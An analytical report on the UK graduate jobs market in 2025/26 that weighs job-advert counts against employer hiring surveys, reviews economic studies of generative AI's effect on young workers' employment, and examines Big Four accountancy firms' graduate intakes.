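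If ISE members' hiring was flat in 2025/26, they still took on about 8% fewer graduates than two years before. In February 2026, HRreview's *Graduate jobs fall sharply as hiring hits lowest level in 13 years* described a weaker graduate market than the ISE had in October.

The ISE's members also hire only a minority of graduates. Greaves's figures come from 181,965 people in a single graduating year. Even if all 31,577 of the ISE's hires and placements had gone to graduates, they would have employed fewer than one in five of that number.

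### The argument between Adzuna and the ISE

The day after the Telegraph's story, ISE (2026) published a reply by Stephen Isherwood, its joint chief executive. He called the 45% fall "clearly concerning" but warned that it didn't necessarily mean an equal fall in jobs. Graduates compete for many posts that employers don't label as graduate vacancies. Employers may also advertise less often because they receive so many applications, or because they find candidates directly through sites such as LinkedIn. He said the ISE's autumn survey would help show whether hiring had fallen as far as advertising.

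The two sides had disagreed in the same way a year earlier. In July 2025 Adzuna and Indeed, another job site, both reported that graduate vacancies had fallen by about a third. *Have graduate jobs really nose-dived?* (Isherwood, 2025) reported a quick survey of 69 ISE employers, whose graduate vacancies had fallen by only 7%. The full survey that autumn found the 8% fall, so the quick survey was close for graduates. It was much less accurate for school leavers, as it found a 23% rise in vacancies and the full survey found an 8% rise in hiring.

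The gap between the falls in graduate adverts and graduate hires is very large over two years. A fall of a third followed by one of 45.6% would leave about 36 adverts for every 100 at the start, while a fall of 8% followed by a stable year would leave about 92 hires.

Isherwood's point about applications may explain why employers advertise few graduate jobs, but it is a weaker explanation for such a large fall in adverts in one year. In 2025/26, when adverts fell by 45%, ISE members received an average of 141 applications per graduate vacancy, barely up from 140. Employers may have taken time to respond to high application numbers, but the ISE's reply contains no figures on how many had changed their methods.

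The fall may also reflect relabelling, since an employer that stops asking for a degree can drop out of Adzuna's graduate count and still hire the same people. Adzuna's figures for ordinary entry-level jobs can't rule this out, because relabelled adverts would be a small share of the total. About 7,000 graduate adverts disappeared between July 2025 and July 2026. If all of them had reappeared as entry-level adverts, they would have made up less than 4% of the 192,864 entry-level adverts.

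Small employers may also explain part of the gap. They are largely absent from the ISE's survey, and Vigar (2026) notes in *Labour Market Briefing* that smaller businesses facing higher recruitment costs were particularly cautious about hiring. If they cut graduate jobs while large companies kept theirs steady, adverts across the market would fall faster than hiring by ISE members.

Accountancy has figures for both job adverts and graduates in work, and they conflict. Brooks (2026), in *Graduates apply for school-leavers jobs as hiring dries up*, cites a 44% fall in adverts for graduate and entry-level accounting jobs, a figure that appears to date from a Telegraph report in June 2025. But ISE's *The graduate jobs market isn’t collapsing* lists accountancy among the occupations with the biggest gains in recent graduates. In human resources, adverts fell by 62%, according to Brooks, and the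 number of graduates also fell. The accounting figures may conflict only because of timing, since many of the graduates in work in 2025 had been hired a year or more earlier. If so, the fall in adverts should appear in the employment figures for later graduates.

### The better match for Deloitte's panel

The ISE's large employers are more like the companies Deloitte polls than Adzuna's are, because Adzuna's figures cover any employer that advertises online. The average salary in Adzuna's graduate adverts was £25,815 in July, only about £1,000 more than a full-time job on the minimum wage. Large companies' graduate schemes generally pay more, so most of these adverts were probably for other graduate jobs.

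Deloitte's July 2026 survey asked CFOs about the past 12 months, which also covers nearly the same recruiting season as the ISE's 2026 report. A net 62% said cost control had reduced their graduate hiring, while the ISE found hiring stable. These results are compatible, because cost control can keep an intake from growing without shrinking it.

However, the ISE's survey could make hiring by large companies look stronger than it was. An employer that closes its graduate scheme has less reason to stay a member or fill in the form. If 10 of 165 similar employers closed their schemes and dropped out, and the other 155 hired as many people as before, the survey would show no change even though total hiring had fallen by 6%. The ISE also represents employers, who may prefer to hear that the market is stable, though it did report the 8% fall a year earlier.

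The ISE's figures are therefore the better guide to the past season for the companies Deloitte surveyed. But Adzuna's come out every month, so they could show a new round of cuts long before the ISE's next annual report.

### Employers that cut and employers that didn't

The 8% fall in the total combines cuts at some employers with increases at others. In 2024/25, 42% of ISE employers reduced graduate hiring, 25% held it steady and 33% raised it, according to Tyler. Subtracting the share that raised hiring from the share that cut it, as Deloitte does, gives a net 9% cutting. The net figures in Deloitte's July survey were much higher, at 62% and 47%, but they concerned the effect of single factors, not the overall change in intakes.

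Hiring of school and college leavers, most of whom become apprentices, rose by 8% in the same season. But 40% of employers cut it and just over a third increased it, so a net balance of employers would have shown a fall.

Combined hiring of graduates and school and college leavers still fell by 5%, because ISE members hire more graduates. The three percentages imply that graduates made up about four-fifths of the total in the previous season. This share is higher than among employers that recruit both groups, because some ISE members recruit only graduates.

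Some employers were shifting from graduates to apprentices, who can cost less in payroll tax. Tyler looked at 55 employers that recruited both groups and gave figures for two years, and found some sign of a shift at 33 of them:

| Change in hiring | Share of the 55 employers |
|---|---|
| Fewer graduates, more school and college leavers | 18% |
| Fewer of both, with a smaller cut for school and college leavers | 25% |
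| Fewer graduates, same number of school and college leavers | 9% |
| More of both, with slower growth for graduates | 7% |

Only the first group, about ten employers, was clearly replacing graduates with school and college leavers. On average, the 33 employers hired 21% fewer graduates and 12% more leavers. An employer that had hired 100 graduates and 43 leavers the year before, the typical ratio, would have hired 21 fewer graduates and five more leavers, making up for only about a quarter of the lost graduate places.

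The shift may also be happening mainly at large companies. Tyler cites government figures showing that apprenticeship starts among people aged 19 to 24 rose by only 0.6%. That figure is roughly comparable with the ISE's 8% at best, because many school leavers start at 18 and fall outside that age group.

Graduates took 16% of the apprenticeships at ISE employers in 2024/25, while school and college leavers took 77%. In the same survey, 42% of employers expected to recruit fewer apprentices at Level 7, the equivalent of a master's degree, a drop that Tyler links to government policy. Graduates could therefore lose places for a reason unrelated to AI or a shortage of money.

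In 2026 the overall total was steadier, but some employers were probably still hiring more graduates and others fewer. Wonkhe's *A slightly better outlook for graduate jobs* (2026) describes the market in the ISE's new results as "in flux". Employers were also offering students fewer internships and placements, according to Times Higher Education's *Employers cut student work experience roles as demand rises* (2026). Since these can lead to permanent jobs, a cut could be an early sign of smaller graduate intakes, or just a way to save money without cutting the main graduate scheme.

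### Applicants for each place

Competition for jobs at ISE employers was as intense in 2025/26 as in the two previous seasons. Employers received 141 applications per graduate role and 96 per apprenticeship. Internship applications rose 27%.

The figures vary widely between industries. In 2024/25, retail, consumer goods and tourism companies received 290 applications per graduate job, about twice the overall figure. Ninety-three per cent of employers told the ISE that they could always or often recruit graduates of the quality they needed.

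The average of 141 applications may also overstate the competition at the biggest recruiters. Dividing the ISE's 1.7 million applications by its 31,577 hires and placements gives about 54 per position, well below the averages for both graduates and apprentices. The ISE may be averaging across employers, so that a company with five places and 2,000 applicants counts as much as one with 500 places and 20,000. Some employers may also have reported hires but not applications. Either way, the average doesn't mean that a graduate has a one-in-141 chance of getting a job, especially since most people apply for many.

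More graduates seem to be applying for jobs meant for school leavers. Brooks, citing the Telegraph, writes that the ISE found a 62% increase in 2026. That figure may well be the share of employers reporting an increase, as the ISE's 40% was a year earlier, rather than the growth in applications. If so, many more employers saw an increase than the year before, but the figure doesn't show how many graduates applied or were hired.

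### Graduates compared with everyone else

Adzuna publishes vacancy figures for all jobs, entry-level jobs and graduate jobs. The July 2025 figures in the table are calculated from its July 2026 counts and the annual changes.

| Adverts on Adzuna | July 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate | about 15,400 | 8,383 | −45.6% |
| Entry-level | about 209,900 | 192,864 | −8.1% |
| All | about 875,500 | 791,490 | −9.6% |

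If graduate adverts had fallen only as fast as adverts in general, there would have been about 13,900 in July 2026. The general fall in adverts therefore accounts for about 1,500 of the 7,000 lost graduate adverts, or roughly a fifth. The rest of the loss is specific to adverts labelled as graduate jobs.

The ISE's figures suggest the opposite. Its members' graduate hiring was stable in a season that ended with total job adverts down by nearly a tenth, so large recruiters were, if anything, treating graduates better than the average job seeker. How much of the fall seems specific to graduates depends almost entirely on which of the two counts is used.

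The entry-level row is weak evidence that companies were still recruiting beginners, because many of the jobs probably required experience. Entry-level adverts reached a record earlier in 2026, when graduate adverts were already near their lowest. But the average salary in entry-level adverts was £38,162 in July, about £12,000 more than in graduate adverts.

Official figures cover the whole economy and don't depend on how employers word an advert. The ONS estimated in its September 2026 release that there were 702,000 vacancies of all kinds, according to FE News' *ONS September 2026 Labour Market* (2026). Vacancies were still falling in the November release, though Vigar reports that the employment rate rose to 75.4% in July to September, from 75.1% a year before.

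Young people were doing much worse than that average. Unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds reached 16.4% in May to July, an 11-year high and 2.1 percentage points more than a year earlier, according to House of Commons Library figures Brooks cites. Vigar puts the number of young people not in education, employment or training at around a million, a level the UK has not exceeded since 2013. She also reports that hospitality and retail, where many people find their first jobs, had lost 140,000 jobs in a year. Few of those jobs were on graduate schemes, so much of the trouble young people faced was outside the market Deloitte asked about.

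Graduates' job outcomes had worsened only slightly by the latest official survey. Of those who finished in 2023/24, 6.8% were unemployed 15 months later, up from 6.2% for the year before. The 6.8% is a share of all graduates surveyed, including those who were studying or not looking for work. Among only those working or looking for a job, the rate was about 8%, still roughly half the rate for all young people. In *A cooling not a collapse*, Jisc, which runs the survey, attributes the change mainly to a subdued economy and cautious employers.

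That survey was too early to settle the argument over 2026, because most respondents answered before the war raised energy prices and before much of the latest fall in graduate adverts. If many graduates failed to find work in the 2025/26 season, official figures on their jobs are unlikely to show it before 2027.

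## Studies that try to isolate AI's effect on young workers

Counts of job adverts and hires can show that companies are recruiting fewer graduates, but not why. To separate AI from other causes, economists usually compare young workers or firms with high AI exposure to those with low exposure, before and after generative AI spread. If nothing else affected the exposed group more over the same period, they can attribute the difference between the two groups' changes to AI.

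### How the comparison works

Bouke Klein Teeselink, an economist at King's College London, explained his version of the method to Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He starts from other researchers' estimates of how many of an occupation's tasks AI can do in about half the time a person needs. He averages these estimates across the jobs a firm's staff do to measure the firm's exposure. He then compares firms with high and low exposure before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

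Suppose a group of accountancy firms with high exposure to AI and a group of builders with low exposure each employ 1,000 junior staff in 2022. By 2025 the accountancy firms employ 850 and the builders 950.

estimated effect of AI = (850 − 1,000) − (950 − 1,000) = −100

Researchers would conclude that AI had eliminated 100 junior jobs at the accountancy firms. They would attribute the 50 job losses common to both groups to something general, such as a weak economy.

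This is right only if the two groups would have changed equally without AI. If the accountancy firms lost 60 juniors because they had switched to home working, AI's true effect was 40 jobs. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups followed similar trends before 2022. Similar trends make the assumption more believable, but they can't rule out a new shock that arrived at about the same time as AI.

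The groups can also affect each other. If the builders hired 30 people who would otherwise have joined the accountancy firms, the estimate of 100 lost jobs is too high. Without those 30, the builders would have had 920 juniors, and the estimate would have been 70. The estimate would be too low if the builders cut trainees to pay for AI software, because the comparison would leave out part of AI's effect.

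### Exposed firms and occupations in the UK

Klein Teeselink applied the method to millions of UK job adverts and LinkedIn profiles from 2021 to 2025. According to King's College London's *New study reveals early impact of AI on job market in UK* (2025), firms highly exposed to AI reduced total employment by 4.5% on average and junior positions by 5.8%. They also became 16.3 percentage points less likely to post new vacancies. Employment fell by 9.6% at high-paying firms and hardly changed at low-paying ones.

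The university's summary gives no margins of error. In *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story*, Serôdio describes the 4.5% as the result for the most exposed firms 18 months after ChatGPT's release, so firms with average exposure would have cut less.

A 5.8% fall in junior staff implies a larger fall in recruitment. Suppose a firm hires 100 juniors a year and each spends three years in a junior job, so it has 300 at a time. If it reduces that number by 5.8%, or about 17 people, over 18 months only by recruiting less, it hires 133 people instead of 150, a drop of nearly 12%. Job adverts fell further, by 23.4% in highly exposed occupations, though adverts can fall faster than hiring, as the dispute between Adzuna and the ISE showed.

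Klein Teeselink told Singh that the result could reflect firms putting off recruitment because they don't know whether they will need the new hires in a few years. His study therefore doesn't establish that AI was already doing juniors' work.

Other UK research seems to show the opposite. *Are we worrying about the wrong workers?* compares an occupation more exposed to AI than 90% of others with one more exposed than only 10%. The more exposed occupation grew between 1.7% and 6.1% faster after ChatGPT's release. Those figures cover workers of all ages, so growth among experienced staff could hide a fall among beginners. That would not fully explain the conflict, because Klein Teeselink also found lower total employment. Both results could be right if exposed occupations grew at less exposed firms. For example, a supermarket that hires data analysts adds to a highly exposed occupation, while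 most of its staff still work in shops and warehouses.

*How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025) estimates that there were 5.5% fewer job postings in the second quarter of 2025 than there would have been if hiring patterns from before ChatGPT had continued. The higher rate of employer National Insurance also took effect that quarter, so some of the shortfall may be due to tax. In *AI and young graduates*, Allas found that adverts had fallen most for the kinds of jobs young graduates typically do, but she thinks AI is only part of the reason.

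Even if AI has reduced office work for young people, that might explain little of the wider fall in youth employment. The share of 22- to 24-year-olds in work fell by 4.8 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, to 66.1%, according to the IFS. Serôdio points out that the steepest job losses among 16- to 24-year-olds were in transport, retail, hospitality and communications, which he describes as the sectors least exposed to AI. The inclusion of communications is surprising, because the ONS found that information and communication businesses were among the heaviest users of AI. The other three sectors fit his argument that most of the damage had causes other than AI.

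### Remote work

The exposed occupations in Klein Teeselink's study also became more likely to offer remote work. Lambert and Schindler argue that remote work makes beginners harder to train and supervise, and that the shift to it explains much of what other researchers attribute to AI. They ranked 683 occupations by AI exposure and by how often employers offered remote work, and found a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

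Their data on new hires come from online CVs, mostly on LinkedIn. UK employers hired an average of about 239,500 people a month into entry-level and junior positions in 2017–19 and 186,200 in 2023–25, a fall of 22%. Senior hires rose by 15%. The junior share of all hires therefore fell from about 64% to 54%.

Lambert and Schindler then estimated how strongly AI exposure and remote work each predicted the fall in the junior share. In the US, the UK, Canada and Australia combined, AI exposure predicted the fall strongly on its own but only weakly once they accounted for remote work. The UK was a partial exception. The table shows their UK estimates for a one-standard-deviation difference in exposure, a typical distance from the average. The 95% ranges are calculated from their standard errors.

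| UK comparison | Remote work | AI exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Between occupations | −1.3 points (−1.7 to −0.9) | −0.9 points (−1.4 to −0.5) |
| Between groups of jobs at individual firms | −2.6 points (−4.0 to −1.2) | −0.2 points (−1.6 to +1.3) |

Across occupations, AI exposure mattered nearly as much as remote work. Across firms, its estimated effect was close to zero, but the uncertainty range includes an effect as large as the one across occupations. The UK results therefore support remote work as a cause without ruling out AI. The uncertainty range for occupations may be too narrow, because part of the calculation relies on differences between regions and the data divides the UK into only four (England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland).

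In UK job adverts, by contrast, neither AI exposure nor remote work clearly predicted a fall in the share asking for three years' experience or less. Employers may have kept the same wording but picked more experienced applicants.

Remote work may also appear to matter more than AI because it is easier to measure. Lambert and Schindler could identify firms that had offered remote or hybrid jobs in 2021–22, and found that the junior share of hires later fell by 1.2 points more at those firms than at similar ones. They had no equivalent record of which firms had adopted AI, only scores of what AI might do, and a poor measure tends to make a real effect look smaller. In their simulations, random errors in the AI scores had to be implausibly large to explain the results. However, a separate check produced estimates of the scores' reliability between −11 and 5, when reliability should lie between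 0 and 1. The errors are therefore probably not random, so simulations that assume random errors are less reassuring.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a US study, provides the most widely discussed evidence that AI is hurting young workers. It uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 million to 5 million employees a month. The researchers first published their findings in August 2025 and have since extended the data to June 2026.

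They divided occupations into five equal groups by AI exposure. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If young people's employment in the exposed occupations had grown by 10% too, it would have reached 110% of its November 2022 level instead of 89%. Actual employment was therefore 19% lower than it would have been with that growth:

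shortfall = 1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and overall employment in the most exposed occupations still grew by about 4%. Total employment among 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 2%, because growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the losses.

Employers mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Young workers at every level of AI exposure became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large for the most exposed. We would expect this if companies were hiring fewer new people.

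Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on what people ask Anthropic's Claude models to do. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly had the AI complete tasks for them, but not where they mostly used it to help with their own work. Remote work doesn't obviously explain this difference between types of AI use, though it could explain why young people suffered more than their older colleagues.

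US government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, found that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% over ten quarters in the most exposed combinations of industry and state, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. The drop in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, yet surveys that Lambert and Schindler cite show that hardly any US firms were using AI at the start of 2023. Employers may have hired fewer young workers because of what they expected AI to do, or something else may have started the decline.

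The size of the Stanford gap may also be specific to ADP's customers, which tend to be larger than the average US firm. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in growth between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 percentage points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where the 95% confidence interval included zero. The gaps were similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the two sources came from education, health and public administration, which matter less for a comparison with Deloitte's panel of companies.

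### Interest rates, over-hiring and offshoring

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make companies more careful about expanding, so they could have reduced hiring even without AI. But to produce the gap in the payroll data, they would have had to hurt young people in AI-exposed occupations more than other workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction jobs, tended to have low AI exposure.

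They tested this and other explanations by comparing otherwise similar occupations. The table shows how much more employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, at firms with records going back to 2018.

| Also taken into account | Estimated gap | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
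| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates make almost no difference. The test is imperfect because its measure of sensitivity to rates comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures effects on companies that make goods. A rise in rates could also reduce work for corporate lawyers and investment bankers by discouraging takeovers. Still, the gap kept widening after rates began to fall.

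Education is a more serious problem, because the gap halves from 18 points to 9 when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, and the range then includes zero. If AI is good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. If something else hurt the market for graduates, such as poorer teaching during the pandemic, 9 points is better. It's impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right. But the researchers also found a gap in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, so trouble in the graduate market can't explain everything.

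The end of pandemic over-hiring could cause a fall in employment that resembles an effect of AI. Technology companies recruited heavily in 2020 and 2021 and may since have returned to normal. Excluding computer occupations hardly changes the gap in the Stanford study, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. In the first months of the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The end of the boom could account for the first 13, which had returned it to its 2018–19 level by November 2022. The other 17 came afterwards.

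This is good evidence that over-hiring is not the whole explanation in the US, but it is less useful for judging any one British employer. A consultancy that hired twice its usual number of graduates in 2021 could still be hiring fewer now to compensate, whatever happened in the average occupation.

Offshoring is harder to rule out because work that people can do from home can often be done from another country. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment also grew more slowly in AI-exposed occupations that are difficult to do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But the remote-work effect that Lambert and Schindler found in the UK could include some offshoring, which the CFOs Deloitte surveyed ranked third among the factors reducing graduate hiring.

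### Studies that found little or no effect

In September 2026 Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu published a paper on recent US graduates through CESifo, a research network in Munich. TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026) reports that they looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had bachelor's degrees and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group was 6.3% in 2022, 7.8% in 2024 and 7.3% in summer 2026. Fairlie and Wu also compared recent graduates with non-graduates of the same age and with graduates aged 30 to 49, and grouped jobs by AI exposure. They found no statistically significant differences.

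This contradicts the Stanford study less than the headlines suggest. Suppose 100 graduates would normally become junior analysts, but companies hire only 80 and the other 20 find work in shops. Employment in the exposed occupation falls by a fifth, but unemployment doesn't change. The payroll data are consistent with such a shift, since young people's employment grew in less exposed jobs.

Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the main monthly survey of US employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried it too and found its results very noisy for young people in particular occupations, because it includes too few of them. The survey could therefore miss a moderate effect of AI. But the CESifo paper does provide good evidence against a large rise in joblessness among American graduates.

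*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) in Washington, similarly argues that AI is unlikely to be the main cause of rising graduate unemployment, because unemployment had risen over three years among both young graduates and young Americans without degrees. The IFS made a similar comparison in the UK. The weakness of this comparison is that some non-graduate jobs, such as customer service, are also highly exposed to AI.

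In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use to official records of people's work and pay for their 2025 paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. Another version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, has the same basic finding. According to Serôdio's summary, earnings in 11 exposed occupations stayed within 1% of what they would otherwise have been, and hours didn't change.

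The Danish study has an important advantage over studies based on exposure scores, because it records whether people actually used AI. But it covers only the first two years after ChatGPT's release, and earnings and hours are not good measures of recruitment.

Hosseini and Lichtinger identified US firms that had adopted AI by looking for job adverts seeking people to introduce it. According to Serôdio, junior employment at these firms fell by 9% within six quarters, while senior employment was unaffected. This method doesn't rely on estimates of what AI might do, but adopters may differ from other firms in ways that affect hiring, such as being under more pressure to save money.

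### The payroll-tax rise

The April 2025 increase in employer National Insurance came too late to explain the start of the decline. The AI-exposed firms in Klein Teeselink's study had already cut employment by May 2024, 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the government didn't announce the tax rise until October 2024. The tax could still have made the later fall worse.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's official forecaster, calculated at the time that the change could reduce employment by the equivalent of 50,000 full-time jobs, according to The Spectator Australia, an opinion magazine. That is less than 0.2% of the roughly 30 million employees in the UK. The forecast covered workers of all ages and did not measure what employers did.

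To measure the tax's effect on young people, a study would need a comparison group that was exempt, such as employees under 21. It could compare the hiring of 20-year-olds and 21-year-olds before and after April 2025. If the tax mattered, hiring should have fallen more among 21-year-olds. But the minimum wage for 18- to 20-year-olds rose much faster than the adult rate in the same month, which would push the result the other way. A study that ignored this could find no effect even if the tax had reduced hiring.

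Apprentices under 25 are also exempt from the tax, so a researcher could check whether companies hired fewer 22-year-olds in ordinary graduate jobs than in apprenticeships after it rose. ISE members were already shifting from graduate jobs towards apprenticeships in the 2024/25 season, but many would have decided on their numbers before they knew about the increase. Most graduates on £32,000 also earn too much for the minimum wage to matter, so this test would be more informative about the companies Deloitte surveys.

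### What the studies imply about the CFOs' ranking

Exposure studies can't confirm or overturn the CFOs' ranking of cost control above AI, because they leave out anything that affects both groups equally. In the example at the start of this section, the accountancy firms lost 150 juniors, and the method attributed 100 of those losses to AI. If cost pressure had cut another 200 junior jobs in each group, cost pressure would have become the main cause, but the estimate for AI would still have been 100.

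Lambert and Schindler's UK data suggest roughly how much of the decline was common to all occupations. The junior share of hires fell by about 9.5 percentage points. Their estimates imply that the fall would have been only about 2.2 points smaller in an occupation one standard deviation below average for both AI exposure and remote work. The junior share therefore fell substantially even in occupations where neither AI nor remote work should matter much. Pressure to save money is a plausible reason, but so are higher minimum wages or a change in who keeps an online CV.

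To separate AI's effect from that of a company's savings drive, a study would need to compare jobs exposed to AI with unexposed jobs at the same company. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this and again found signs of a decline among young workers in exposed jobs. However, these estimates varied in precision and changed more than their other results when they improved the data. The finding modestly supports the CFOs who named AI, because a company-wide cut wouldn't produce this pattern.

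Klein Teeselink's study is the most relevant to large UK companies. It covers British firms and finds the biggest falls at those that pay well, as many large graduate recruiters do. Lambert and Schindler's comparison of UK firms is also relevant, but too imprecise to show whether AI had a moderate effect or none. The Stanford study covers many large employers, but outside the UK. Its results for professional and financial services are the most likely to apply to the UK. The Danish and CESifo studies cover workers' earnings, hours and unemployment abroad, so they provide little evidence about graduate intakes at British companies. The IFS figures are British but cover young people across the whole economy.

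The UK hiring studies also stop in 2025, while the CFOs were forecasting the year to July 2027. In the US, the shortfall among young workers in jobs exposed to AI grew by four percentage points in the 11 months before the CFOs answered. If the UK followed the same course, the CFOs had reason to expect a larger effect from AI than British researchers had measured.

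## What large graduate recruiters have done

Deloitte's UK firm hired about 1,500 people at the start of their careers in 2026, roughly as many as in each of the previous two years. Deloitte is one of the Big Four accountancy firms, along with EY, KPMG and PwC. They are among the UK's largest graduate recruiters, and they sell audits, tax work and consulting to the kind of company whose CFO answers Deloitte's survey. Their trainees traditionally do a lot of routine checking and drafting, which AI can increasingly do. If AI were already closing graduate schemes across the country, we would expect these firms to be among the first affected.

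The Big Four's intakes also show actual hiring decisions, while the CFOs' answers about the year ahead were expectations. But the Big Four are a narrow sample. Trainees at banks, retailers and engineering companies do different work, so steady hiring by accounting firms wouldn't rule out cuts there.

### Deloitte's own intake

Deloitte took on more than 1,400 early-career recruits in 2024 and almost 1,500 in September 2025, with another 98 due that December, according to Accountancy Age's *Deloitte brings nearly 1,500 new graduates and apprentices into UK workforce* (2025). For 2026, Deloitte announced a total of more than 1,500. This included 1,353 graduates, apprentices and placement students starting in a single week. The other 150 were recruits to its technical academies, which give beginners 12 weeks of paid training in subjects such as software development. Of these, 130 had already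 moved into Deloitte's technology teams and 20 had yet to start at the academies.

Deloitte called this intake "consistent with previous years", but 1,353 is about a tenth lower than the number who started in the main week of 2025. Including the December starters in 2025 and the academy trainees in 2026 makes the fall about 6%. The comparison is rough because Deloitte doesn't seem to have included the same programmes each year, but on any of these counts its hiring fell far less than the number of graduate adverts on Adzuna.

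The number of graduates among the recruits is less clear. The 2026 intake included undergraduates on 12-month placements and 182 apprentices on BrightStart, which offers professional and degree-level qualifications. Deloitte could therefore have replaced some graduates with apprentices or students without changing the total.

Deloitte kept its intake roughly level while bringing AI into trainees' work. Its 2025 recruits learned to use PairD, the firm's generative AI platform, in their first weeks. From September 2026 Deloitte also changed its three-year training programme for audit graduates in England and Wales because AI was altering juniors' tasks, according to ICAEW's *How Deloitte is reshaping its audit training for the AI age* (2026). Deloitte wanted graduates to learn faster.

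### The Big Four since 2023

The Big Four's combined intake of graduates and apprentices fell from 6,500 in 2023 to 5,400 in 2025, according to the Oman Observer's *Accountancy firms cull 1,100 graduate positions* (2025). The table combines the article's figures with later ones. PwC's 2023 figure is calculated from a reported 20% fall over two years.

| Entry-level recruits | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
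|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | – | more than 1,400 | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| EY | – | about 1,600 | about 1,600 | about 1,600 |
| PwC | about 1,600 | 1,500 | 1,300 | about 1,300 |
| KPMG | nearly 1,400 | – | about 1,000 | – |
| All four | 6,500 | – | 5,400 | – |

KPMG made the deepest cut, of almost 30%. Deloitte and EY together took on 400 fewer people in 2025 than in 2023, a fall of about 11%.

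The four firms had made most of the cuts by autumn 2024. Of the four, only PwC cut its intake in 2025, by 200 places, so roughly 900 of the 1,100 places must have gone the year before. Because employers settle their numbers so far ahead, most of those decisions probably date from 2023, when few UK businesses used AI. The firms may have cut places because of what they expected AI to do, but AI was probably not yet doing much of their trainees' work.

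Since then AI has improved greatly, but hiring has been flat for at least a year at the three firms that have published figures for 2026. If AI had been the main cause of the cuts, we would expect hiring to have kept falling. AI could still be preventing a recovery, since a firm that can handle new work with the same number of trainees doesn't need to restore the places it cut.

Two smaller accountancy firms have been recruiting more young people. Grant Thornton planned to hire 340 UK graduates and school leavers in 2026, 30% more than the year before and its most in three years, according to Oman Observer's *Major accountancy firm plans 30% graduate hiring*. The increase of about 80 places equals 7% of those lost at the Big Four. Forvis Mazars (2026) took on 268 trainees, including a record 93 school leavers, up from 79. Both firms do similar work to the Big Four and can buy similar software,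 so AI doesn't force every accountancy firm to recruit fewer beginners.

### PwC's explanation

On 7 October 2026 PwC's UK chief executive, Marco Amitrano, said he expected the hiring of young people across professional services to "push back up". *PwC chief* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that he rejected the claim that AI would reduce the number of young people PwC hires. He blamed economic instability and low investment, which he called "the pinch point of the last year or two". PwC confirmed that it had hired about 1,300 entry-level recruits, about as many as in 2025, but had no firm number for 2027.

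Amitrano had given a similar reason when PwC cut its intake in 2025, writing in The Times that many businesses were "watching and waiting" (Fortune, 2025). Companies that postpone takeovers and new projects buy less advice, so their advisers need fewer trainees. Oman Observer also linked the Big Four's cuts to a decline in advisory work. But Tech.co's *PwC Set To Cut 200 Entry-Level Jobs As Chief Looks To AI* attributed PwC's lower intake to AI as well as the economy.

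PwC could have afforded the 200 trainees it cut from its intake. Its profits rose by 20% to £1.37 billion in the year to June 2025, which the firm put down partly to cost management, and average partner pay edged up to £865,000. Over the same year, its headcount in the UK, the Middle East and the Channel Islands fell by 6%. At £36,050 each for salary and payroll tax, the 200 trainees would have cost about £7 million a year, or 0.5% of profits. A finance chief at a firm doing this well could still truthfully give cost control as the reason for a smaller intake.

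Amitrano's account fits the CFOs' ranking of cost control above AI, but he dismissed AI as a reason, while at least 47% of the CFOs expected it to reduce their own graduate hiring. He also has reasons to play down AI's role, because PwC needs ambitious students to keep applying, and clients might ask for lower fees if they thought software was doing the work of junior auditors.

His prediction can be tested when the economy improves. If weak demand has held back recruitment, the Big Four's intakes should grow as clients start spending again. If intakes stay at about 5,400 through a strong recovery in advisory work, AI becomes a much more likely explanation. PwC's 2027 intake will be an early sign, but one firm's figure for one year won't be conclusive.

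### Fewer people leaving

Accountancy firms also need fewer trainees when their qualified staff stay longer. They normally train more people than they intend to keep, and once qualified, many move to other companies, some of which become clients. *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training* (Ward-Brennan, 2026) reports that AI and the weak economy have slowed these departures and reduced graduate intakes.

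Suppose an audit practice has 3,000 qualified accountants and 20% leave each year. It needs 600 newly qualified people to replace them. If only 15% leave, it needs 450, a quarter fewer, even with the same clients and no AI. It will also have too many accountants for a while, because three years ago, when it expected more departures, it recruited the people who are now qualifying.

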